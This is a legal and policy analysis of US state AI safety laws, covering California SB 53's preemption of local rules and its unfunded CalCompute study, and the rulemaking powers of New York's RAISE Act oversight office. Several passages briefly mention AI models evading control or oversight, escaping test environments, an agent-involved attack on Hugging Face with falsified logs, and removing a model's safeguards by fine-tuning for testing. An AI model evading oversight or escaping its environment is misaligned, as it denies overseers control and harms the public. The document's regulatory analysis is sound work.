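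California already restricts its cities much as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would restrict states. Section 5(f) of SB 53 preempts any rule, ordinance or other law that a city, county or other local agency adopted on or after 1 January 2025, if it is "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" and concerns how they manage catastrophic risk. The cut-off falls almost nine months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the section would preempt even an ordinance from the spring of 2025.

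The clause covers a narrow subject. A city can still regulate how employers use AI in hiring, how shops use it to set prices, and where companies build data centres, and it can set rules for its own departments. As the clause is worded, a city could even regulate catastrophic risks from companies that are not frontier developers, such as a laboratory with a dangerous but specialised biological model.

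A harder case would be a city ordinance requiring an off switch in every AI product sold there. A frontier developer could argue that an off switch is a way of managing catastrophic risk, because that term includes a model evading control. The city could answer that an ordinance covering thousands of products is not "specifically related" to frontier developers. That answer would be weaker if the city aimed its rule more closely at the most powerful models.

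Section 5(f) voids local laws but does not block lawsuits under state law. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53 itself, but city attorneys in California's largest cities can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, one of the two laws on which Attorney General Rob Bonta based his case against OpenAI.

More than 100 California cities, including Los Angeles and San Francisco, can also argue from their status as charter cities, which govern themselves under a local charter. Article XI, section 5 of the state constitution lets their ordinances on "municipal affairs" prevail over conflicting state statutes, but state law prevails on matters of statewide concern. Courts ask whether the state and city laws actually conflict, whether the state law addresses a statewide concern, and whether it is reasonably related to that concern without interfering more than necessary in local government.

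Two California Supreme Court decisions show how this works. In *California Federal Savings & Loan Association v. City of Los Angeles* (1991), the court held that the state's system for taxing savings banks overrode a Los Angeles business tax. In *State Building and Construction Trades Council v. City of Vista* (2012), it held that a charter city did not have to follow the state's wage rules on construction projects it paid for itself.

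Courts would probably strike down a local licensing scheme for frontier models under this test, because the victims of a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 covers could live anywhere. A city could argue that SB 53 does not expressly declare the subject a statewide concern, but courts decide that question for themselves, so the omission is unlikely to change the outcome.

A purchasing rule would have a better chance. If San Francisco refused to buy models from developers that lack an independent audit, it would be deciding how to spend its own money, as Vista did. The city could also argue that a buyer's conditions are not "regulation."

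### New York City's hearing

None of the ten sections of the RAISE Act, 1420 to 1429, voids local rules. Under section 1424, the act's duties add to those under other law, which helps a city that wants to set stricter rules. New York's constitution would still bar New York City from adopting local laws that are inconsistent with general state laws. A developer could also claim that the state has taken over regulation of the whole subject.

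The city has shown interest in testing those limits. On 5 October 2026, its council held a hearing on AI that the city calls the first of its kind in the world, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026). Former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind testified. One of them, Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had drawn wide attention the month before, told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path.

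Council Speaker Julie Menin asked company representatives to put a number on the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know and it did not matter whether the figure was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because none of those was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", KSAT reports. The council could question the companies directly but could not make them produce an estimate, which is a practical limit of hearings as a source of evidence.

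Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* describes the bills then pending before the council. The table shows how section 5(f) might apply if a California city passed the same measures.

| New York City proposal | Would section 5(f) void it in California? |
| --- | --- |
| Ban certain AI models that lack outside validation and a human-operated shutdown, with penalties of up to $25,000 per instance | Probably in part, if it singled out frontier models; checks on privacy or discrimination should survive |
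| Protect employees and some contractors who report a substantial and specific threat to public health or safety | Arguable, because the rule would reach many employers and many lesser dangers |
| Let people sue companies that lacked reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse | Probably not, if it covered AI companies generally |
| Make city agencies report certain AI safety incidents within 24 hours | No, because it governs the city's own agencies |

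The New York City Council can pass AI laws on more local subjects. Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* reports that the council voted 44 to 5 in November to ban surveillance pricing, in which a business uses personal data and algorithms to charge people different prices for the same thing. Section 5(f) would not stop a California city from copying that ban.

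### Uniform rules or local experiments

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December where he warned that states might define AI products differently and impose conflicting duties. He said the cost would fall hardest on smaller businesses, some of which might withdraw from the strictest states. His association's chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, about $561 billion of it from extra tax revenue as AI spreads faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions.

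The small-business argument is weak against laws like SB 53, which apply only to companies that train enormous models. A better argument for uniformity is that a developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it cannot easily build one version for Oakland and another for Fresno. The strictest city could therefore set the rule for the whole country, although nobody outside it could vote for its council. In an emergency, a developer might also have to notify dozens of local offices while trying to contain the incident, and sensitive details could leak from any of them.

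Fiefia, who was on the same panel, called the states "laboratories of democracy" and objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and section 5(f) bars California's cities from regulating those same risks. Butler argued that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them, which is possible only if some state has tried them first.

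Local experiments could show whether outside auditors find faults that developers missed, how much an audit costs, and whether contractors come forward when a law protects them. Catastrophes are too rare for a comparison between cities to show which rule best prevents them. Section 5(f) prevents California's cities from running most such experiments on frontier developers, so the state's Department of Technology will have less evidence for its yearly review. New York City can still run them, and its whistleblower bill would go further than the RAISE Act by requiring reports to the mayor and council on AI-related complaints.

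## The CalCompute study

University researchers could give California's legislators evidence about AI models that is independent of the companies that build them, but some of this research needs more computing power than a university can easily afford. SB 53 requires a study of how the state could provide that computing power through a public cluster called CalCompute. The requirement does not take effect until legislators fund it, which they do not appear to have done. An independent group is writing a report instead, with the approval of the responsible agency.

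### What section 11546.8 orders

Section 11546.8 of the Government Code, in the text that AGORA reproduces, creates a consortium within the Government Operations Agency, the parent agency of the Department of Technology. The consortium must design a framework for CalCompute, a computing cluster, which is a set of connected computers that work together as a single system. The cluster would support research that benefits the public and give more people access to computing power. It would have to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and staff to run the platform and train its users. The consortium must make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California.

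The consortium has 14 unpaid members. The Secretary of Government Operations appoints eight: four from universities and national laboratories, and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three from other interested groups, such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The secretary serves in the governor's cabinet, so the governor's administration would fill a majority of the seats.

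By 1 January 2027 the agency must send the legislature the consortium's report, which has to contain:

1. a survey of California's existing public, private and nonprofit cloud computing infrastructure;
2. the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, with possible sources of funding;
3. recommendations on how to govern and operate it;
4. recommendations on its use, including a process for choosing users and projects;
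5. an analysis of the state's technology workforce, with recommendations for strengthening it;
6. a detailed description of any proposed partnerships or contracts with companies and other nongovernmental bodies;
7. recommendations on how the project can give priority to current public sector workers.

The consortium dissolves once it has submitted the report. SB 53's other reports are annual, so an agency can correct a mistake in the next one. If the price of AI chips doubled six months after the CalCompute report, the consortium would no longer exist to revise the cost estimate.

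### The missing appropriation

Subdivision (k) of Section 11546.8 makes the whole section operative "only upon an appropriation in a budget act, or other measure". No other part of SB 53 has such a condition. Until legislators appropriate money, the consortium does not legally exist, nobody has the power to appoint its members, and the agency is not required to complete the study or meet the section's reporting deadline.

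The estimated initial cost is small. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 draft, gives the agency's estimate of $2.5 million for contractors, planning and staff. The agency could not break this figure down. Running the cluster afterwards could cost the University of California an unknown but potentially significant amount. Legislators knew the bill itself provided no money, because the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists "Appropriation: No".

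Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 budget seems to have funded CalCompute. Legislators passed the 2025 budget before SB 53 became law. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the cluster, said that the legislature had still appropriated nothing and that the consortium had no members. According to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026), Daniel Romo, who directs the independent group now writing the report, says that the state left CalCompute out of its budget during a review that month. Legislators could have restored the money before they passed the budget in June, but nothing in Romo's account suggests that they did.

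California could still fund CalCompute in 2027. CalMatters reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supported doing so during his campaign, and a state-commissioned proposal from November 2026 would fund it with a surcharge on AI companies' audit fees. SB 53 sets no minimum, so even a small appropriation would bring section 11546.8 into force. But the 1 January deadline would have passed by then, so the agency would already be late unless legislators also changed the date.

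### The unofficial report

Romo told StateScoop that his group decided to form the consortium itself and that the Government Operations Agency "gave us their blessing". The group includes researchers from seven California universities, among them Stanford and the University of Southern California.

Although the agency approved the group, it is not the consortium that SB 53 describes. The agency could not fill the seats that belong to the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee, and without an appropriation it had no power under section 11546.8 to fill its own. The unofficial group therefore does not have to include labour organisations or consumer advocates. It also has no duty to dissolve, and Romo hopes to turn its survey into a map of computing resources that the group keeps up to date.

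The group is also campaigning for the project it is studying. In a funding appeal that was online by July 2026, it calls itself CalCompute, a nonprofit that advocates public computing infrastructure and is "not a government agency". It also claims a "mandate" to write the report, but section 11546.8 does not give it one. The official consortium would also have assumed that CalCompute should exist, but three separate authorities would have chosen its members. Legislators have good reason to check the unofficial report's cost estimates carefully.

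The appeal asked donors for $3,700 for language models to help with research and writing, and $10,000 to rent computing power. The total is about 0.5% of the agency's estimated cost for the official study. The group planned to finish its survey and cost analysis in September, but StateScoop reported on 1 December that the survey was still in progress and the report was expected by 1 January.

### What researchers could test

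None of the seven required elements concerns the duties of AI developers. A report could therefore meet every requirement without making a recommendation on higher penalties or compulsory audits. Any effect on SB 53's rules would have to come later, from what researchers learned by using the cluster.

Section 11546.8 refers only to AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" and does not mention safety testing, although the Office of Senate Floor Analyses describes the cluster's purpose as "AI research and safety testing". The recommendations on choosing users and projects could therefore determine how useful CalCompute is for safety. The consortium might propose reserving a fifth of the cluster for testing powerful models, or it might leave testers to compete for time with medical researchers and start-ups.

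Testing a model usually takes far less computing power than training it. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters on D tokens (the fragments of words that a language model processes) takes about 6ND operations. Producing T tokens of output takes about 2NT. Testing therefore uses a fraction

2NT / 6ND = T / 3D

of the training compute. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and a university's tests produced 1 billion, the tests would use about 1/45,000 of the compute that went into training. Long trials of AI agents use many more tokens, but a public cluster could still be useful without coming close to the size of a company's.

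The cluster could run only models whose weights the researchers had. They could download an open-weight model such as Qwen, test whether it helps with making weapons, then remove its safeguards by fine-tuning and test it again. They could not do this with a closed model, which outsiders normally use only through the developer's service.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why independent computing power might matter. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The investigators relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. CalCompute might have let them do some of this work with an open-weight model, at no cost to OpenAI. They would still have needed OpenAI's records of what its agents did.

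CalCompute could make researchers less dependent on companies for computing power, but it would not give them access to companies' closed models or internal records. SB 53 gives universities no right to either. Legislators would have to create that right by requiring developers to provide access, which the CalCompute report does not have to address.

### Industrial policy or groundwork for regulation

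CalCompute can reasonably be described as industrial policy, meaning public support for a chosen industry, inside a safety law. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said CalCompute would give "startups and researchers" the resources to develop large AI systems, and the bill's sponsors hoped it would help smaller startups in particular. Two of the report's seven elements concern the workforce, and the University of California, the cluster's preferred host, supported the bill. Romo calls safety oversight "such a small aspect of what we're talking about".

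CalCompute was in SB 53 before most of the safety rules. In April 2025, California's Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) listed the bill's subject as "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". Wiener expanded the bill into a transparency bill that July. The earlier, vetoed SB 1047 had also called for a consortium to design a public cluster.

A modest CalCompute cluster would do little to help anyone train a frontier model from scratch. Suppose it had 1,000 chips, each performing 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second. Reaching 10^26 operations would take 2.5 x 10^8 seconds, or about eight years, even if nobody else used the cluster. This is one response to people worried about AI risk, who might object that subsidised computing power would help more people build dangerous models.

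Fine-tuning an existing model is much cheaper, but it could create a legal problem for safety researchers. A university that fine-tuned an open-weight frontier model to test the model's safeguards might technically become a frontier developer, like Airbnb in the earlier example, and might then have to report critical safety incidents to the state. The consortium's recommendations on using the cluster could address this.

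Supporters of CalCompute can reply that a state needs independent expertise to regulate AI well. Legislators writing a testing standard would need advice on which tests work, preferably from people who do not depend on the developers for jobs or contracts. Auditors are not fully independent either. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports. A university with its own computing power would have less reason to worry about a company's goodwill, at least when it tests open-weight models.

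This argument depends on the assumption that independent researchers lack computing power, but they already have other sources of it. The federal National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource has supported more than 800 research projects since January 2024, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) runs a statewide AI computing network that serves community colleges and California State University campuses. Echelman (2026), in *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers*, reports that some colleges are building their own facilities and that the University of California is discussing an expansion.

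If these are enough for safety testing, CalCompute would add little, and the state might do better to fund researchers or require companies to give them access. The report's survey could help settle the question, but only if it covers which tests researchers had to abandon for lack of computing power, which a count of each institution's machines would not show.

CalCompute's funding sources could also affect its independence. Section 11546.8 lets the University of California accept private donations for the cluster and does not exclude AI companies. If OpenAI paid for a large part of it, researchers investigating OpenAI would again depend on the company's support.

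New York has gone further with public computing, though not through the RAISE Act. An opinion article in CalMatters (2025) describes Empire AI as a $400 million initiative to build public computing infrastructure through a consortium of universities. That amount is 160 times the estimated cost of California's study. The UC CalCompute Coalition calls Empire AI the closest American counterpart to CalCompute. Empire AI exists to support research, and the RAISE Act does not direct it to test frontier models or advise the DFS office. Its researchers could choose to do either, but they too would need developers' permission to test closed models.

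## New York's oversight office and its power to write rules

New York gives one office most of the jobs that California divides among several agencies. The DFS office collects incident reports, registers large frontier developers, charges them for its costs and advises on changes to the RAISE Act. It can also write binding rules, which no California agency can do for the main duties in SB 53. The office can probably demand much more information than the act now requires. But it cannot change which companies the act covers, and a court would probably strike down a rule requiring developers to hire outside auditors.

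### The bargain that created the office

Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In a memorandum that DWT quotes, she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Legislators introduced the amending bill, S8828, on 6 January 2026, and it passed its second chamber on 11 March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

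The original version regulated the safety of the models themselves. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, before releasing a frontier model in New York, a developer had to test it for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill did not specify how large a risk was unreasonable, so Hochul's objection had some merit.

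Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describe other provisions that the rewrite removed or weakened.

| Subject | Original bill | S8828 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing a model | Testing before release, and a ban if the risk was unreasonable | No ban; large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
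| Test for a large developer | Over $100 million spent on compute to train frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered if the compute cost at least $5 million | No separate clause |
| Events to report | Included events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm |
| Unredacted safety documents | Available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | Kept by the developer for five years |
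| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Mondaq also lists a yearly independent audit among the original duties. Earlier drafts had an audit clause, so Mondaq may be describing a draft rather than the bill that passed. S8828 has no audit clause.

The original bill's wider reporting duty would have made a case like the attack on Hugging Face simpler. The state could have argued that the attack showed an increased risk, without relying on the deception clause or a generous reading of "harm".

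S8828 cut back some of the law's requirements, but it also created a regulator, the DFS office. It made large developers pay for the office and authorised it to write rules. Whether the rewrite weakened the law in the long run depends partly on how far the office can restore those requirements by rule.

### What developers must file and pay

The office must run a channel for incident reports, which must include the same four items as California's. New York's 72-hour deadline avoids the doubt about when California's 15 days begin, because it starts running as soon as a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In the earlier example, a developer that had the essential facts about its falsified logs on 3 March 2027 would have to report the incident by 6 March, even if its lawyers were still debating whether the definition applied.

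Large frontier developers must also register. Section 1428, in the New York State Senate text, forbids them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, contacts and main owners. A privately held company must list everyone who holds 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company has to list only holders of 50% or more, and many public companies have no such holder. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of a model passes to someone else or the information materially changes.

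The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed a statement, so outsiders will know which companies accept that they are large frontier developers. California does not publish this information. The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office". The office could use this clause to ask how much compute a developer has used, which outsiders often cannot find out.

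Large developers pay the cost of administering the act in "pro rata shares", but the act does not specify how to calculate them. The state budget sets aside $10.4 million for computer systems and staff, according to a Russian-language report, Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*. If five developers split that sum equally, each would pay $2.08 million. If they split it by revenue, a company with 60% of the group's revenue would pay $6.24 million and one with 1% would pay $104,000. The office still needs the legislature to appropriate the money before spending it, so it cannot use industry funding to grow without legislators' approval.

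The office's own penalties are small. After notice and a hearing, it can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a statement or correct a false one, plus any unpaid assessment. A company that refused to register for all of 2027 would owe $365,000 in daily penalties. The clause is also badly drafted because it applies to anyone operating a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines.

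The Attorney General must sue for the state to collect larger sums, and might treat a missing statement as failure to transmit a required document. New York's Executive Law separately lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop repeated illegal acts in business, and the RAISE Act preserves existing remedies. A company that persistently operated without registering could therefore face a court order as well as a fine.

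### The yearly report

From 1 January 2028, the office must report annually on incidents and the safety of frontier models, and it may recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act. It could propose higher penalties, mandatory audits, whistleblower protections or a ban on releasing certain models.

New York's office will also have better evidence for its recommendations than California's Department of Technology, because it receives the incident reports and the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. If several summaries described models evading oversight in ways that the definition of an incident did not cover, the office could recommend a wider definition before anyone was hurt.

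The office cannot put all of that evidence in its report, which has much the same limits as California's incident summary. Legislators may therefore receive a recommendation without the details on which the office based it.

S8828 requires the office to send its report to the governor and certain legislators, none of whom has to reply. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* calls it a "public report", but S8828 doesn't require the office to publish it.

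### What the rulemaking section authorises

Section 1429 authorises the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would promote safety and transparency in line with the act's purpose. Examples in the section include information after a critical safety incident and sending safety frameworks to the office.

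The provision allowing the office to "consider" extra requirements is more naturally read as letting it impose them, which is how Morrison Foerster interprets it. The sentence appears in a section headed "Rulemaking authority". A developer could argue that "consider" only means to think about a requirement, but the office would not need statutory permission to do that.

The examples also suggest a limit on the rules the office can write, because all of them concern information that developers would give to the state or the public. None would make a developer run a particular test, install a safeguard or delay a release. The first sentence allows broader rules only if they "implement" the act, meaning that they carry out something already in it.

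### How New York courts limit agencies

The leading case on agencies that make policy is *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). New York's Public Health Council had broad statutory power over matters affecting public health, and used it to restrict smoking in many indoor public places. The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, struck the rules down. It relied on four circumstances:

1. The council had weighed health against economic and social interests by itself, as its exemption for bars showed.
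2. It had written a comprehensive code from scratch, without guidance from the legislature, instead of filling in the details of an existing policy.
3. Legislators had repeatedly tried to agree on the subject and failed, amid public debate and heavy lobbying.
4. Writing the rules had not required the council's special expertise in health.

Later courts have treated these as considerations to weigh together, and an agency can win even if one of them counts against it. In 2014 the Court of Appeals used them to strike down New York City's 16-ounce limit on containers of sugary drinks. But in *Garcia v. New York City Department of Health and Mental Hygiene* (2018), it upheld a flu vaccine requirement for children in city-regulated child care because legislators had specifically given the city's health authorities power over vaccination.

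The court may also uphold only part of a regulation. *LeadingAge New York v. Shah* (2018) concerned limits on executive pay at health care providers that receive state money. The court let the health department restrict how providers spent state money on executive pay, but not how much they paid executives from other sources. Likewise, if the DFS office adopted a package of rules, the court could strike down only the parts that stray too far from the act.

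In 2022 the same court upheld a Department of Financial Services rule that sellers of life insurance and annuities must act in the customer's best interest. It rejected the argument that the rule was too vague.

### Which rules the office could adopt

The table applies these cases to rules the office might want. No court has yet interpreted section 1429, so the middle rows are predictions.

| Possible rule | Within the office's power? |
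| --- | --- |
| Set forms, filing dates and each developer's share of the costs | Clearly |
| Require a follow-up report after a critical safety incident | Clearly, if "consider" includes "adopt" |
| Require developers to send their safety frameworks to the office | Clearly, on the same condition |
| Specify how much detail a framework must contain | Arguable, probably yes |
| Require reports of dangerous events that are not critical safety incidents | Arguable, probably yes |
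| Count a teacher model's compute towards a distilled student's total | Arguable, probably no |
| Require yearly outside audits | Arguable, probably no |
| Change the 10^26 threshold or the $500 million revenue test | No |
| Rewrite the definition of a critical safety incident | No |
| Ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk | No |

The 10^26 threshold is the provision that the office most clearly cannot change by rule. Legislators put the number in the statute, and in *Jones v. Berman* (1975) the Court of Appeals held that an agency cannot make a rule that is inconsistent with the statute it administers. The RAISE Act also requires the office to recommend "updates to this article", which suggests that the office cannot make them itself. New York's threshold will therefore become outdated in the same way as California's unless legislators act.

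The office has a little more freedom over how to count operations. It could explain which work counts as part of the original training run. Counting a teacher model's compute towards a distilled student would be riskier, because the act counts operations used to train the model in question. The rewrite also dropped the original clause on distillation, so a court might conclude that the office was restoring a provision legislators had removed.

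The office also cannot remove the requirement that a developer's loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if someone is hurt. It could interpret unclear wording, for example by deciding whether the "harm" from a catastrophic risk must itself reach catastrophic size. But New York judges would not have to accept its answer, because they decide questions of pure statutory interpretation for themselves.

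A separate reporting duty would have a better chance. The office could, for example, require developers to report every escape of a frontier model from a test environment within 30 days, whether or not it injured anyone. This would leave the definition of a critical safety incident unchanged, and section 1429 expressly refers to "additional reporting". Developers would argue that legislators deliberately chose the narrow definition when they dropped the wider one. The state has the stronger argument, because the same legislators wrote section 1429 in the same bill.

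Such a rule might let the public see more about a near miss than about an incident that killed someone. The RAISE Act exempts reports of critical safety incidents from New York's Freedom of Information Law, under which the public can request state documents. It does not exempt reports of lesser events unless the office passes them to another government body, and an agency cannot create a new statutory exemption by rule. To keep those reports private, developers would have to rely on the general exceptions in the Freedom of Information Law, such as the one for trade secrets.

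The office could also make safety frameworks less vague by specifying what counts as describing a subject "in detail". It might require each framework to name the tests the company uses and the result at which it would add safeguards. The company would still choose that result. If the office set one result for every company, the rule would come close to the safety standard that the rewrite removed.

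### Audits

Compulsory audits are the most important of the doubtful cases. The office's best argument is that the act already covers them. A framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and the effectiveness of its safeguards, and the developer must follow the framework. The office could say that a yearly audit merely implements this duty. Its parent department also has long experience with audits, which would help under the fourth consideration in *Boreali*.

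The other three factors count against an audit requirement. The office would have to decide how to balance developers' costs against safety. It would also have to invent the details, such as who may act as an auditor and what the auditor may see, because S8828 contains none of them. Legislators and lobbyists have been arguing about audits since the RAISE Act's early drafts.

A proposed successor, RAISE Act 2.0, complicates the office's position. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more authority over model development and possibly limit the computing power companies use. If legislators pass it, the office will not need to rely on section 1429 for audits. If they reject it and the office orders audits anyway, opponents could compare its action to the Public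 Health Council's regulation of smoking.

The office might try to require audits indirectly, by making every disclosure statement include an auditor's report. The act says the statement must contain all the information the office requires, but a court would probably treat such a rule as an audit requirement. A safer rule would make developers send the office any outside assessment they already commission. The office would learn which companies had none, and could note this in its yearly report.

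Hochul also said in September that the state could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office could probably require developers to disclose whether they can shut a model down and how often they have tested that ability. Ordering them to build a kill switch would be much harder to justify under the current act.

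### What the department did for banks

The Department of Financial Services has previously tightened one of its own rules, a cybersecurity regulation known as Part 500 that took effect in March 2017. The regulation applies to banks, insurers and other companies that operate under a licence or similar authorisation from the department. They had to run a cybersecurity programme, appoint a chief information security officer, report serious cybersecurity events within 72 hours and certify their compliance every year.

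In November 2023 the department adopted much stricter requirements. The largest companies must now arrange independent audits of their cybersecurity programmes, though they may use internal auditors free from management's influence. Companies that pay a ransom to hackers must report the payment within 24 hours and explain it within 30 days. The highest-ranking executive and the security officer must both sign the yearly filing. The department issued both the original rule and the amendments under its existing powers over financial companies, without a new statute.

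Davis Wright Tremaine expects that the department may seek a similar leading role in AI. The firm's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act gives the department authority over large frontier developers that Part 500 does not cover.

Part 500 shows that the department is willing to strengthen its rules, but much of its power over banks does not extend to AI developers. The department licenses banks and insurers, examines their records and can revoke their licenses. It can also enforce Part 500 without going to court, usually through a settlement. PayPal, for example, agreed to pay $2 million in January 2025. Banking and insurance laws also require the department to keep these companies sound, a broad aim it can cite when it writes a new rule.

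The RAISE Act gives the office no express power to refuse a complete disclosure statement because a company's models are dangerous, or to revoke one after an accident, so the statement is not a licence. The act also gives the office no power to inspect a developer's premises or demand its internal records. If a developer breaks its safety framework, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

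Even a valid new rule might be hard to enforce. The Attorney General can seek penalties when a company fails to publish or transmit a document required "under this article". That phrase should cover a new report that the office requires by regulation. Most other breaches of a regulation are not on the act's list of violations, so a company might face no penalty for them under the act.

RAISE Act 2.0 would put several ideas from Part 500 into statute. According to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, the bill would require annual outside audits, a senior officer's certification of filings and quarterly reports on research that AI carries out. Fines would be up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. The bill would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, including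 a well-funded start-up with little revenue. The office could not make these changes to fines and coverage by rule.

### Progress by December 2026

On 21 September, Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, who is deputy director for the RAISE Act. WRFA reports that other department staff with technology and cybersecurity experience were already working on the law, and that more full-time employees would join over the following weeks and months. Finance.ua reports that the state had not given a final number.

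The office may later have to divide its attention, because the governor describes it as a central body for digital safety generally, with frontier developers as its first subject. The description appears in a press release carried by EIN Presswire, *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with the DFS office to review safety frameworks. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. The unit will also develop policy proposals, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), so legislators may receive its proposals before the DFS office's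 first report.

Under S8828, developers must have a disclosure statement on file from 1 January 2027, when the rest of the act also takes effect. Some press reports wrongly give an earlier date. Spangler wrote that the state would start requiring developers to register in November 2026, and WRFA wrote that they would have to do so "come November". EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office opened its registration portal on 10 November. Developers could register from that day, but the state could not penalise them for waiting until the new year.

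According to National Law Review, the department has also issued guidance on the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. The guidance sets a deadline of 30 days after each calendar quarter, so a summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April.

Neither National Law Review's guide nor the other accounts of the office's preparations from November mention a proposed regulation. Section 1429 does not take effect until 1 January 2027, and S8828 lacks a clause, common in New York bills, that lets an agency adopt the necessary rules before a law takes effect. The office could still draft rules before that date.

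Once the office proposes a rule, the State Administrative Procedure Act requires at least 60 days for public comment. After formally proposing amendments to Part 500, the department took about a year to revise them in response to comments and finalize them. At that pace, a rule proposed in January 2027 would become final around the time of the office's first yearly report.

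## Update mechanisms with more force in other laws

Legislators can ignore California's reports, and New York's DFS office can write rules only within the limits of the RAISE Act. Other laws require a response to each recommendation, let an agency change who is covered, or end a rule unless legislators renew it. None of these designs guarantees stricter rules. The European Union has been able to change the compute threshold in its AI Act without new legislation since August 2024 but has not done so. However, its legislature took less than eight months to postpone some of the Act's main duties.

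### Recommendations that require an answer

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents in the United States. It cannot make rules, so it sends recommendations to those who can. The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to reply in writing to any recommendation it sends the Secretary. Under the statute, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *49 USC 1135*, the Secretary must say whether the department will start procedures to adopt all or part of the recommendation, or will refuse it. The Secretary must include a timetable when accepting and reasons when refusing.

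The NTSB then grades the reply. According to its *Status Explanation*, if the agency believes the evidence still supports the recommendation, it can ask the recipient to reconsider.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts the rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. The figures vary so little that they are probably cumulative, which would hide a bad year. In July 2019 the NTSB said it had issued more than 14,900 recommendations since its creation, that recipients had on average acted favourably on more than 80% of them, and that about 1,200 were open at any time.

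These rates do not show how much the duty to respond achieves, because the NTSB also sends recommendations to airlines, manufacturers and others whom this section does not oblige to reply. Results for aviation regulators alone look weaker. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a 1996 report by Congress's auditors, found that by October 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration had implemented 64% of the significant recommendations examined, which three oversight bodies, including the NTSB, had made in the early 1990s. Werfelman's *NTSB* describes a later review in which 7 of 19 aviation recommendations had received an "unacceptable response". Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* reports that hundreds of recommendations have gone unresolved for years while agencies debated whether the benefits justified the costs.

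If SB 53 had a similar clause and the Department of Technology recommended on 1 January 2027 that the revenue test be lowered to $100 million, someone would have to accept or refuse by 1 April and explain any refusal. But the Department of Technology submits its recommendations to the legislature, whereas the Secretary of Transportation heads a department that can write rules. Each chamber of the legislature controls its own procedure, and a court is unlikely to order it to hold a vote or publish reasons. A duty to respond would be easier to impose on the governor, or on a regulator such as the DFS office, which could carry out some recommendations itself.

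### The EU's adjustable compute threshold

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model is in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the act presumes if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider may contest this presumption.

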